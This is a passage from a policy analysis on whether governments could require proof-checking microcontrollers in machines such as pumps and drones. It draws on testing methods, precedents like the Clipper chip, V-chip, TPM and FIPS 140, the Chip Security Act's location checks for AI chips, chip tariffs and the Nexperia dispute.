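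The required sample hardly grows with the size of the shipment, so testing is much easier for large importers. A thermostat maker that imports a million microcontrollers could easily spare 299 for testing, and could probably use them afterwards. A laboratory equipment company that imports 2,000 would have to test about one chip in seven for the same assurance. Inspectors must also choose the samples themselves, preferably by buying them on the open market, because a dishonest seller would supply compliant chips for testing.

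Testing a sample of chips catches only the violations that the test can detect. To check that the silicon matches the approved design, a specialist would have to remove the chip's layers one by one and photograph them under a microscope. Legacy chips are easier to examine this way because their features are larger, but the process destroys the sample and takes expensive equipment. It makes sense as an occasional check on a manufacturer, but no customs office could do it routinely.

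Customs officers would probably use a simpler method, such as looking up the declared part number on a list of approved models and sending an occasional sample to an accredited laboratory, one that an official body has found competent to do the tests. The government already uses such laboratories to test cryptographic modules. A loose microcontroller would be fairly easy to sample, but if it were soldered inside a thermostat, the officer would first have to know it was there.

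A hardware bill of materials would supply that information. The FAR Council decided against requiring one for Section 5949, but the Defense Department may soon do so for some purchases. The White House's *Securing America’s Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials* (2026), a July order, directs the department to require contractors to trace every component, material and piece of software back to the raw materials. The requirement would cover purchases the Secretary considers relevant to national security. The department's guidance is due by January 16, 2027, and regulations must follow within 90 days after it is completed.

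Because the order includes software, these lists could record which version of a proof checker each controller runs. If researchers later found a bug in one version, the department could look up which machines needed an update. The lists would contain only what suppliers reported, so officials would need to test samples in a laboratory to verify them.

### Costs and delays

Certifying a proof-checking microcontroller has no market price yet, but the cost of reviewing existing paperwork gives a lower bound. Estimates in the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) imply that it would cost $1,065 for officials to review each seller's disclosure of a banned chip. Reviewing a circuit design and testing samples would surely cost much more, but the chipmaker would pay for most of that work only once per model.

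The delay could matter more than the fee. A member of the Coalition for Government Procurement warned that changing the chips in a medical device may require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration, which can take years. A hospital pump might therefore have to wait for approval of its new microcontroller and then for approval of the pump itself. Unless regulators allowed a faster process for small changes, each important update to the checker could start another review, which would give manufacturers a reason to leave known bugs in place.

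### A trial on one kind of controller

The best test of whether inspectors could enforce a function requirement would be a trial on one kind of product, such as controllers for water pumps. An agency could pay for prototypes that run a proof checker as software on a mid-range microcontroller. A referee would then secretly alter some of the boards. On some, the checker would be switched off or out of date. Others would have an ordinary chip with a false label, or a second route to the motor that bypasses the checker. Several laboratories would try to identify the altered boards without knowing how many there were.

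The trial would need enough boards with each kind of fault. For instance, if a laboratory caught the fault in all 59 test boards that had a hidden second route, the agency could be 95 per cent confident that the laboratory would miss fewer than 5 per cent of similar boards. The agency should also record the cost, the waiting time and how often laboratories rejected good boards.

If laboratories reliably found the false labels but missed the second routes, a certificate for the chip would be of little use, and regulators would have to test whole machines. If they found nearly everything at a price pump makers could afford, the difficulty of detection would no longer be a strong objection to a requirement for pumps. Drones would need a separate trial because they have more controllers and more ways to receive commands.

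The agency should test origin certificates at the same time. It should choose products that sellers have certified as free of banned chips and trace every chip in them through factory records. The Semiconductor Industry Association defends these certificates but gives no error rate for them.

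## What happened when governments required functions built into chips

A proof checker that passes every inspection is still useless unless manufacturers build it in and owners switch it on. Since the 1990s, the US government has tried to get other functions built into everyday electronics, sometimes by law and sometimes through its own purchases. The Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones, had almost no private buyers. All but the smallest new televisions got a V-chip, which lets parents block violent programmes, but most parents never used it. A security chip for computers was much more successful, and a testing scheme for encryption products has lasted three decades. Congress is now close to requiring security checks on exported AI chips.

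### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It encrypted telephone calls so that criminals and spies couldn't listen, but gave the police a way to decrypt them. The National Security Agency designed it and kept the encryption method secret.

Every Clipper chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government kept a copy of each key, split in half between the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury Department. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with legal authority could record the call, read the serial number, collect both halves of the chip's key and use them to decrypt the call's key. To stop users from leaving the block out, the receiving chip refused to decrypt a call until it had checked the block.

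Clipper had a check much like the one Tegmark and Omohundro want, but it could be fooled. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the check relied on a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. On a prototype card with a closely related chip, finding one took about 42 minutes on average. That was too slow for a phone call but practical for a file or an email, which the sender could then protect with strong encryption that the police couldn't unlock. Correcting the fault would have meant making new chips.

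Officials kept Clipper voluntary and tried to create a market for it by ordering devices themselves. AT&T had developed a telephone encryption device that used an older method, and the company agreed to switch the device to Clipper. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of them. The administration also made Clipper devices easier to export than other strong encryption. Hardly anyone else bought them, and by 1996 the government had stopped promoting the chip.

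Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government, but Clipper was already struggling. An American company that wanted private calls had little reason to pay for a device whose keys the government held, and a foreign company had even less. Outside experts couldn't freely examine the encryption method. Free software such as PGP already offered strong encryption for email without giving the government a copy of the key.

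A proof checker would benefit a pump's owner more than Clipper benefited a caller, because the owner also wants to keep the motor from running too fast. But if an American agency held the keys that change the pump's speed limit, foreign buyers would have much the same reason to avoid the pump as they had to avoid Clipper.

### The V-chip

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress told the FCC to require V-chips in televisions with screens of 13 inches or more. The FCC gave manufacturers until July 1999 to include the chip in half of their new models and until January 2000 to include it in all of them. Because it had clear instructions from Congress, the FCC avoided the kind of legal defeat it later suffered over the broadcast flag.

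Broadcasters send a rating code with each programme. A parent chooses a level and a password, and the television blocks anything above that level. The technology was cheap because televisions already had most of it. A 1990 law had required manufacturers to include a decoder for captions, which travel in a part of the signal that viewers don't see. The ratings travel in the same part, so the same decoder could read them.

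Factories in every country complied with the requirement, and within a few years most families owned a V-chip. But surveys by the Kaiser Family Foundation, which studies health policy, found that 7 per cent of parents used it in 2001, 15 per cent in 2004 and 16 per cent in 2007.

In the 2007 survey, 82 per cent of parents had bought a television since 2000, but only 43 per cent of those knew that it had a V-chip. Of the parents who knew, 46 per cent had used it, which works out to 16 per cent of all parents. Most of the parents who tried it found it very useful, so the main problem was that most buyers didn't know they had it. But in an Annenberg Public Policy Center study that followed 110 families with V-chip televisions, most never programmed the chip, and some mothers who wanted to use it couldn't get it to work.

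A V-chip that nobody has programmed lets everything through, like a proof checker with an empty specification. The V-chip also relies on the television industry to rate its own programmes accurately, so even a working chip can let through a violent film if the network has given it a mild rating.

A pump has an advantage over a television because an engineer at the factory can set its speed limit before anyone buys it. The rule would have to require the pump maker to set this limit. Otherwise officials could report full compliance while most of the checkers did nothing.

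### The security chip in computers

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores a computer's encryption keys and records which software loads at startup. It can sign that record, which makes it the usual source of attestations on a PC. It began as a small separate chip, but many processors now include its functions.

In July 2007 the Defense Department ordered that its new computers, from servers to handheld devices, include TPM version 1.2 or later where such technology was available. Because of that condition, the department could buy compliant laptops immediately and still buy types of equipment for which no TPM existed. A 2014 instruction kept the requirement.

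The order required a chip that manufacturers were already selling. The Trusted Computing Group, a consortium of technology companies, had published the standard for it, and many business laptops included it. Microsoft had just released a version of Windows that could use the chip to encrypt a computer's disk, so that a laptop thief couldn't easily read the files. This protection was useful to the Defense Department, and banks and hospitals wanted it too.

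TPMs later spread to home computers, mostly because Microsoft required TPM 2.0 for most new Windows 10 computers in 2016 and for Windows 11 in 2021. The Defense Department's order probably gave manufacturers another reason to keep fitting the chip, but nobody can measure its effect, because there was no comparable market without the order.

Many TPMs sat unused, like V-chips. But Microsoft could give people a reason to turn theirs on, because Windows 11 required a TPM. Some people learned that their computer had one only when Windows 11 came out and they had to find the setting to enable it.

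The TPM also drew critics in the early 2000s, who feared that software and media companies would use it to control what people could run on their own machines. Its design reduced this threat, because a TPM mainly records and reports what has loaded, and an owner could switch it off. Letting owners switch off a proof checker would make it much easier to sell, but much less useful against an attacker.

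China restricted foreign TPMs and developed its own version with Chinese encryption methods. The Trusted Computing Group then designed TPM 2.0 to support different countries' methods, including China's. Makers of proof checkers might likewise have to support different countries' keys and specifications.

Of the four older cases, the TPM comes closest to a hopeful precedent for proof-checking hardware. But a separate TPM costs roughly a dollar in a computer that costs hundreds, whereas adding ten cents to a one-dollar microcontroller is a 10% increase. The Trusted Computing Group recognised that TPMs were too expensive for small devices and wrote a lighter specification called DICE, which gives a chip an identity that changes if someone alters its software. DICE can't check a proof, but it could help a cheap controller report which version of a checker it runs.

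### Thirty years of testing encryption

Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must buy products that meet Federal Information Processing Standard 140 (FIPS 140). The standard covers "cryptographic modules", which can be chips, software or complete devices. Accredited private laboratories test each module, NIST and the Canadian government review the results, and NIST publishes a list of those that pass. The scheme began in 1995, and in 2002 Congress took away agencies' power to waive the standard.

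This federal purchasing rule requires a specific function in both American and foreign products. In the early years, NIST reported that laboratories found security flaws in almost half of the modules they tested. Companies could fix those flaws before an agency bought the modules.

Manufacturers put up with the tests because federal customers require them, and some banks and other private buyers ask for the certificate too. An official who doesn't understand encryption can still look up the product on NIST's list, about as easily as checking a chipmaker's name against Section 5949.

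The main complaint is delay. Laboratory testing can take months, and by 2024 a company could then wait more than a year for the official review. NIST began issuing temporary certificates for some modules to shorten the queue and started a project to automate more of the testing.

Each certificate also covers a particular version of a product. If a company fixes a bug, the new version may need further review, and until that review is finished, an agency has to choose between a certified product with a known fault and a repaired one without a certificate. The owner of a certified pump controller would face the same choice if someone found a bug in its proof checker.

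Changing the standard takes even longer. The government approved the current version, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019. Laboratories started testing against it in September 2020, and NIST's timetable kept certificates under the old version active until September 21, 2026, after which old modules move to a historical list. Agencies can keep using those modules in existing systems if they accept the risk, but shouldn't choose them for new ones. The change took seven and a half years, even though manufacturers, laboratories and buyers were already familiar with this kind of testing.

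Certification missed some serious problems. In 2017, researchers showed that chips from the German company Infineon, including some TPMs, had been generating weak encryption keys since at least 2012. Some of the affected products had FIPS certificates. NIST standardised a method for generating random numbers, called Dual_EC_DRBG, and withdrew it in 2014 after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had put a back door in it. A laboratory could correctly certify that a product followed this method even though the method itself was faulty.

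FIPS 140 is the best administrative model for proof-checking hardware, and a laboratory could test the checker itself in much the same way. The model would help less with the rest of the machine, because an encryption method should give the same output in a router as in a laptop, but a water pump and a dentist's drill need different speed limits.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the anti-smuggling bill for advanced AI chips, would cover much more expensive products. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced it in May 2025 (Reuters, 2025).

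The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July of that year, gives four kinds of example of the "chip security mechanism" that Commerce would require on exported chips:

1. Regular inspections or stock counts at the buyer's approved site.
2. Regular certificates from an American company that controls and operates the chips.
3. Signals between the chip and a trusted server, which show roughly where the chip is.
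4. Other methods that Commerce decides can establish the location with significant confidence.

The draft applies to chips and computers under certain export control codes and lets Commerce narrow the list to products for AI data centres.

The original bill set a deadline of 180 days for the basic requirement, which was later extended to one year. Under the March 2026 text that Rehman quotes, Commerce would also have a year to write a rule on reporting chips whose location nobody can confirm, including any that show signs of tampering. It would have two years to study stronger mechanisms, and could require them up to two years after finishing the study. If the bill became law this month, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, when Section 5949 takes effect, and any stronger one might not arrive until December 2030.

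Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks these deadlines are far too long. Rehman also points out that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence.

The bill is much easier to comply with than a proof-checking rule would be, because the basic mechanism only has to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. If Congress copied those words into a law on proof-checking microcontrollers, chipmakers could say, probably correctly, that no feasible product existed yet.

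### Whether AI chips can report where they are

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

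The chip industry had tried to stop it. Earlier that month, Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have NIST and industry engineers evaluate the technology before requiring anything.

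The technology they doubted uses the speed of light to limit where a chip could be. Dorsey (2026) explains in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that a server can send a signal to a chip and time the reply. The chip signs the reply with a key that stays inside it, so another device can't easily answer in its place. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres, because light travels only about 1,200 kilometres in that time, there and back. That rules out mainland China. A smuggler can't make the reply arrive sooner, and delaying it would only enlarge the area where the chip could be, which would itself look suspicious.

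Researchers have demonstrated this on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the trade associations have set an impossible condition, because they want proof that the system works worldwide before anyone may require it worldwide.

Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, but its engineers seem to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and sponsors the bill, described his technical discussions with the company to MIT Technology Review in November. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Nvidia's representatives said they could of course do it, but they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

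Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection isn't neutral, but Nvidia's later actions support it. On November 30 the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for verifying chips' locations. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and its records feed into Commerce Department audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no starting date, and that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not an approved data centre from a nearby warehouse.

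The word "infeasible" is therefore hard to defend, especially since the July draft would also accept inspections. "Untested" is fairer if it means untested at full scale and against determined smugglers. Both words would fit proof checking on microcontrollers much better, because nothing like Fleet Intelligence exists for it.

### Reporting a location and blocking a command

Foster originally wanted more than location checks. Reuters reported before the bill was introduced that he also planned to have regulators stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. That would have been much closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro propose, because chips would have had to meet a condition before they could run.

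The July draft moves away from it, stating that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch, or to require location checks built into the hardware. Foster intends to introduce a separate bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. But the version that won a unanimous committee vote provides for reporting on chips without stopping them from running, which suggests that Congress is much more willing to accept monitoring chips than controlling whether they run.

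China objected even to the possibility of tracking. On July 31, 2025, when the bill had been in Congress for only two and a half months, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether there were back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell in China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely.

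Nvidia denied having any such functions. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should have no back doors or kill switches, and cited Clipper as a warning. Beijing may have had other motives, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the episode shows that a proposed American requirement can cause trouble for a product that doesn't have the required function. When senators moved to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

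Some companies think that tracking would help sales. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six of them wrote to congressional leaders in support of the act, arguing that it would bring faster export approvals and larger deals. In Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with customers in Malaysia, worries that new export rules will slow down honest customers, but says that his company will adopt Nvidia's tool if it helps them get approval. Tracking is worth having here because the government controls something the buyer wants, which is seldom true of pump controllers.

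As of December 5, the bill is close to passing but is not yet law. Senators put it in a package of amendments to the fiscal 2027 defence bill in July, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). House and Senate leaders later agreed to include it, and on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, expected the text within days and notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Scott at a hearing on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

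### How a proof checker compares

| Function | Standard when the rule began | Main benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Secret government design | Police access to calls | Few private buyers |
| V-chip | Public; TVs already had the decoder | Control for parents who set it up | Required in new TVs; 16 per cent of parents had used it by 2007 |
| TPM | Public; products on sale | Safer data on stolen computers | Normal in PCs |
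| FIPS 140 | Public | Tested encryption | Lasting rule with long waits |
| AI chip location check | Working prototypes and Nvidia's tool | Possibly faster export approval | Not yet law |
| Proof checker on a microcontroller | None | Protection from dangerous commands | No commercial product |

The V-chip was cheap enough to get into televisions, but that didn't lead parents to use it. The TPM was also cheap, and its owners had a reason to turn it on. FIPS 140 works even for buyers who don't care about encryption, because they can't complete certain federal purchases without it. These cases suggest putting proof checkers first in equipment whose owners already fear dangerous commands, such as hospital pumps or power station controls, and making the equipment maker responsible for loading the specification.

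Getting buyers to trust the hardware is harder. Clipper's owners had to trust the American government with their keys, while a TPM's owner could keep control of the chip. A utility and its foreign competitors would have less to fear from a proof checker if each could set the limits on its own pumps. But Tegmark and Omohundro also want to stop people who own a drone or a DNA synthesiser from misusing it, so the owner can't decide what the machine may do. Hardware that its owner controls would therefore sell most easily but do least against terrorism.

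None of these cases shows a government successfully demanding a function that nobody had built. An agency could cautiously work around this by borrowing the Defense Department's wording for the TPM and requiring proof-checking controllers "where available". This would cost almost nothing today and would give the first company to produce one an immediate advantage. But a buyer who preferred the old controller could always say that the new one wasn't available, so the agency would need a public list like NIST's to check against.

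## Whether American purchases and tariffs could move the legacy chip market

A public list of certified controllers would matter only if enough customers had to buy from it. Federal agencies buy a few per cent of the chips Americans use, and the chip tariff covers a similarly small share. Most foreign chips reach the United States inside finished goods, where the chip tariff doesn't apply to them. The purchasing ban affects those goods only when a federal agency buys them.

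### How much of the market Washington can reach

In comments to the White House budget office, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) puts direct sales to the government at about 1.7 per cent of chip revenue in the United States, or less than $2.3 billion. The worldwide figure is 0.9 per cent. Both shares come from a 2023 survey of how customers use chips and exclude chips inside commercial products such as laptops.

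Federal agencies spend about $10 billion a year on computers, phones and other IT hardware. If chips make up a third of that hardware's value, as one consultancy estimated for electronics in 2021, this adds roughly $3.3 billion to the total, bringing it to less than 4 per cent of the chips Americans use. Chips in federal cars, pumps and medical equipment would raise the share, but probably not enough to make the government a dominant customer.

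Direct chip imports are also small compared with American chip use. Miller (2025) estimates in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* that Americans used $156 billion worth of chips in 2024, a quarter of world sales. The United States reported importing only $40 billion worth, about 3 per cent of world chip imports. Around $50 billion more arrived inside phones, cars and dishwashers and was not counted as chip imports.

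Very few of the loose chips come from China. Miller puts these imports at $4 billion for 2023. In the first half of 2025, the United States imported $2.1 billion of chips from China, compared with $13.0 billion from Malaysia and $12.0 billion from Taiwan, according to Opportimes (2026). These statistics can be misleading, because many of the chips that arrive from countries like Malaysia were only packaged there.

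| Chips | Approximate annual value | Share of 2024 world chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Sold directly to the US government | Under $2.3 billion | 0.4 per cent |
| Inside federal IT hardware | $3.3 billion (rough estimate) | 0.5 per cent |
| Imported loose from China | $4 billion | 0.6 per cent |
| All chips used in the United States | $156 billion | 25 per cent |

These figures cover chips of every generation, and customs codes don't separate legacy chips from newer ones, so America's exact share of legacy imports is unknown. If Americans use a quarter of the world's legacy chips, as they do of chips in general, few manufacturers could ignore a rule that covered every product sold in the United States. But the purchasing ban and the chip tariff together cover perhaps a fifteenth of that market.

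American chipmakers don't depend heavily on Chinese factories either. BIS reports that chips from foundries in China made up less than 2 per cent of American chip suppliers' sales in the Commerce Department's survey.

### What the chip tariffs did

The 25 per cent tariff of 2018 sharply reduced imports of Chinese chips shipped on their own rather than inside other products. *Certain Effects of Section 232 and 301 Tariffs Reduced Imports* (2023), a summary of a study by the independent U.S. International Trade Commission, estimates that the Section 301 tariffs cut American chip imports from China by 72.3 per cent on average between 2018 and 2021. It also estimates that they raised American chip prices by 4.1 per cent and the value of American chip production by 6.4 per cent. The tariffs cut imports of Chinese computer equipment by only 5 per cent.

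American importers bore nearly the full cost, because Chinese sellers didn't lower their prices to offset the duty. The study doesn't estimate how the Section 301 tariffs affected companies that build products from chips, so it can't show whether thermostat makers, for example, lost sales to foreign competitors.

Some of the trade later came back. China sold the United States $3.88 billion of chips in 2018, or 10.3 per cent of American chip imports, according to Caixin Global's *Trump Spares Semiconductors in Latest Tariffs but Risks Mount for Chinese Chipmakers* (2025). Miller's figure for 2023 is about the same in dollars. The data company CEIC also finds that these sales recovered in value under President Biden, although China's share of the American market stayed well below its earlier level.

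The effect of the increase to 50 per cent in January 2025 is harder to assess. Imports in the following six months were $2.1 billion, close to the 2023 pace, which suggests that doubling the duty had little immediate effect. But the comparison mixes two sources, and companies may have stocked up in case tariffs rose again. Many buyers who could easily switch suppliers had probably already done so after 2018.

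Chinese chipmakers have had plenty of other customers. Caixin Global reports that their exports shifted towards India, Vietnam and South Korea. According to Chinese customs figures in Tom's Hardware's *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (2026), China exported 179 billion chips in the first half of 2026, at an average price of about 99 cents. Their total value was 96 per cent higher than a year earlier.

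Most of that increase came from a worldwide rise in memory prices. In January and February, the value of chip exports rose by 72.6 per cent but the number of chips by only 13.7 per cent. The totals also include foreign chips that Chinese companies only packaged or tested. Even so, the figures imply exports of about $90 billion in the first half of 2025, and only about 2 per cent of that was loose chips for the United States.

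Chinese exporters in general have found other markets too. Michigan Public's *China's trade surplus surges 20% to a record $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that China's total exports rose 5.5 per cent in 2025 despite falling sales to the United States. Xiang Ligang, the analyst quoted by Ma, expects China's range of markets to soften the effect of broader American chip tariffs. He was speaking to a state-run newspaper, but the trade figures support his prediction.

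### Whether Section 301 tariffs work

In August 2026, two trade specialists at the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that the new Section 301 tariffs on China face legal hurdles and haven't produced the intended economic results (Kennedy and Reade, 2026, *Section 301 Tariffs and China*). They added that the tariffs make it harder for the United States and its allies to act together against China's trade practices.

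USTR justifies the chip tariff by arguing that Chinese companies can reach Beijing's market-share targets only by displacing foreign ones. It also argues that relying on one country makes any disruption more costly, whether or not Beijing causes it deliberately.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission shares that concern. *Chained to China* (2025), a chapter of its report to Congress, calls legacy chips "a likely future vulnerability". The commission warns that if Chinese factories drive competitors out of business, American manufacturers may soon need Chinese chips for a wide variety of electronics.

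A supporter of the tariffs could therefore reply to Kennedy and Reade that China's trade surplus is the wrong measure of success. The 2018 tariffs reduced direct imports of Chinese chips, and American production rose. But they did nothing about Chinese chips inside imported products, which account for much of America's dependence. Rhodium Group's 2024 analysis, *Thin Ice*, concludes that a tariff on the chip alone "doesn't move the needle" if the aim is to stop American companies from buying cheap Chinese chips.

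If the tariff succeeded on USTR's terms, it would also become less useful for promoting proof-checking hardware. A waiver for certified chips can influence only companies that would otherwise pay the duty, and fewer companies would pay it if the tariff drove Chinese chips out of the market.

Companies that still import Chinese chips may be unusually reluctant to change chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association cites a Commerce Department estimate that the median price of legacy wafers from Chinese foundries was 10 per cent lower than elsewhere. That saving is much smaller than the duty, so these companies probably have a reason other than price. With microcontrollers, the reason may be software. Rhodium Group explains that manufacturers program them with their own code and need a strong reason to take the trouble of switching. Switching to a certified microcontroller would involve the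 same trouble.

### When a certified chip would pay for itself

A simple model shows when a tariff waiver would persuade a chipmaker to add a proof checker. The maker builds a certified version if

*c* + *F*/*N* < *T*

where *c* is the extra cost of making each chip, *F* is the one-off cost of redesign and certification, *N* is the number of certified chips it sells in the United States, and *T* is the tariff it avoids on each one.

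In an illustrative case, the controller costs one dollar, the tariff is 50 per cent, and redesign and certification together cost $5 million. Each certified chip therefore avoids 50 cents in duty.

| How the chips enter the United States | Certified chips sold | Redesign cost per chip | Tariff avoided per chip | Most the circuit can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5 million | $1.00 | $0.50 | Not worthwhile even if free |
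| Loose | 50 million | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Inside finished products | 5 million | $1.00 | Nothing | Not worthwhile even if free |
| Inside finished products | 50 million | $0.10 | Nothing | Not worthwhile even if free |

A maker that sells 5 million loose chips would spend $1.00 per chip on certification to save 50 cents per chip in tariffs. If the circuit also added ten cents to the cost of each chip, certification would save the maker money only if the tariff exceeded 110 per cent. With the same ten-cent circuit, a maker that sells 50 million chips would save a net 30 cents per chip, and the break-even point is 12.5 million chips.

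The result changes if all 50 million of the maker's controllers enter the United States inside finished products, such as thermostats from Mexico. No importer then owes the chip tariff, so a waiver is worth nothing and the maker keeps its old design. If some of the controllers enter as separate chips, the maker could certify only those, but it would need at least 12.5 million of them to break even.

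A tariff on the chips inside products would restore the incentive. Miller recommends one for Chinese chips, but not for chips from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Southeast Asia, because those countries don't put up similar barriers to American companies. That makes sense as trade policy, but a tariff on only Chinese chips would give a manufacturer in Dresden no reason to add a proof checker.

The model makes simplifications that could change its result. A company might reuse the circuit in many chips, which would make later redesigns cheaper. The importer pays the tariff, so the chipmaker benefits only if importers buy more certified chips or pay more for them. A company with a Shanghai supplier might also find it cheaper to move production than to certify the chip.

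Some supporters hope that manufacturers would put the checker in every chip instead of making a separate American version. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, American chip companies made less than a fifth of their sales by volume in the United States between 2021 and 2024. A typical company would therefore add the checker to at least five chips for every one it sold there. At ten cents per chip, that is at least 50 cents per American sale, enough to cancel the benefit of the waiver even before the cost of the redesign. The company would put the checker in every chip only if foreign customers also valued it, or if running two production lines cost even more.

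The redesign would cost more per chip if it were spread over federal sales alone. If a maker sells 50 million controllers a year in the United States and the government buys 1.7 per cent of them, that is 850,000 chips. Spread over one year of those sales, the redesign would cost $5.88 per chip, so the government would have to pay almost seven dollars for a one-dollar controller. The Defense Department might accept that price for a missile, but a supplier of office thermostats would probably give up the contract.

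It could be cheaper for the government to pay for the redesign. The maker of 5 million chips would then save 50 cents on each by adding a ten-cent circuit. Redesigning a thousand controller models at $5 million each would cost the government $5 billion.

A broad tariff would probably cost the economy much more. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), by the think tank ITIF, estimates that a 25 per cent duty on all American chip imports would cause a loss of $170 per person in the first year, or roughly $58 billion nationwide, and a cumulative $4,825 per person by the tenth year. The cost would be lower once importers could avoid the duty by buying certified chips, but someone would have to develop those chips first.

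### Nexperia and the risk of retaliation

An American requirement could also lead Beijing to withhold chips. A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, showed how quickly that can affect factories elsewhere. Nexperia makes simple, cheap parts such as diodes and transistors, many for cars.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on essential goods to take control of Nexperia's major decisions. It feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production to China. A Dutch court suspended him in early October. On October 4, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's operations in China.

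The company depended heavily on those operations. A Nexperia manager in China says in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) that about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan before the dispute. Within weeks, car factories were running short of chips. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and Nissan made smaller cuts in Japan.

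The immediate crisis eased after Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. *Nexperia's China Chip Shipments Resume Amid US-China Trade Truce* (Chaiyaporn, 2025) reported at the start of November that shipments from China were about to restart. The Dutch government suspended its order later that month.

The fight over Nexperia hasn't ended. In July 2026, the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to support talks between the companies, according to *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (Wang, 2026). But by September, a Chinese court had frozen Nexperia assets worth $300 million for four years, according to *Китайский суд заморозил активы Nexperia* (Dexter, 2026). *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a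 competing supply chain in China.

That supply chain developed quickly. After Nexperia's European side stopped sending wafers to China, the Chinese side found other sources. Its top executive claims that it went from the cutoff to mass production on 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, in the state-run China Daily). *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) describes a company that may end up with separate Chinese and European networks.

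Most of Nexperia's parts can't run programs, so a proof-checking requirement wouldn't apply to them, but car factories stopped when they couldn't get them. Beijing could respond to a rule about microcontrollers by withholding diodes, and a pump maker with certified controllers couldn't finish its pumps without them.

The case shows what Beijing can do, but it is weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to a hardware requirement. Beijing was reacting to a foreign government's takeover of a Chinese-owned company, which is far more provocative than a technical standard. A requirement that Chinese manufacturers could meet might cause little trouble, especially if compliance let them avoid existing duties, but retaliation would be more likely if the rule also required American keys.

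Beijing could also answer with tariffs. The Congressional Research Service (2026) estimates that in April 2025 average duties reached 164 per cent on Chinese goods entering the United States and 146 per cent on American goods entering China. By February 2026 they had fallen to 34 and 31 per cent. American chipmakers have a lot to lose in another round of tariffs, since they make about two-thirds of their revenue outside the United States.

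### How long uncertified controllers would remain

Even if every new controller had a proof checker, most machines would keep their old controllers for years. The federal purchasing ban exempts equipment already in use, and a proof-checking rule would probably do the same.

If a kind of machine lasts *L* years and the machines' ages are evenly spread, the share of those in use when a rule begins that are still running *t* years later is roughly 1 − *t*/*L*. The service lives in this table are assumptions.

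| Machine | Assumed life | Still uncertified after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 5 years | None | None | None |
| Office thermostat | 10 years | 50 per cent | None | None |
| Car | 15 years | 67 per cent | 33 per cent | None |
| Industrial pump | 30 years | 83 per cent | 67 per cent | 33 per cent |

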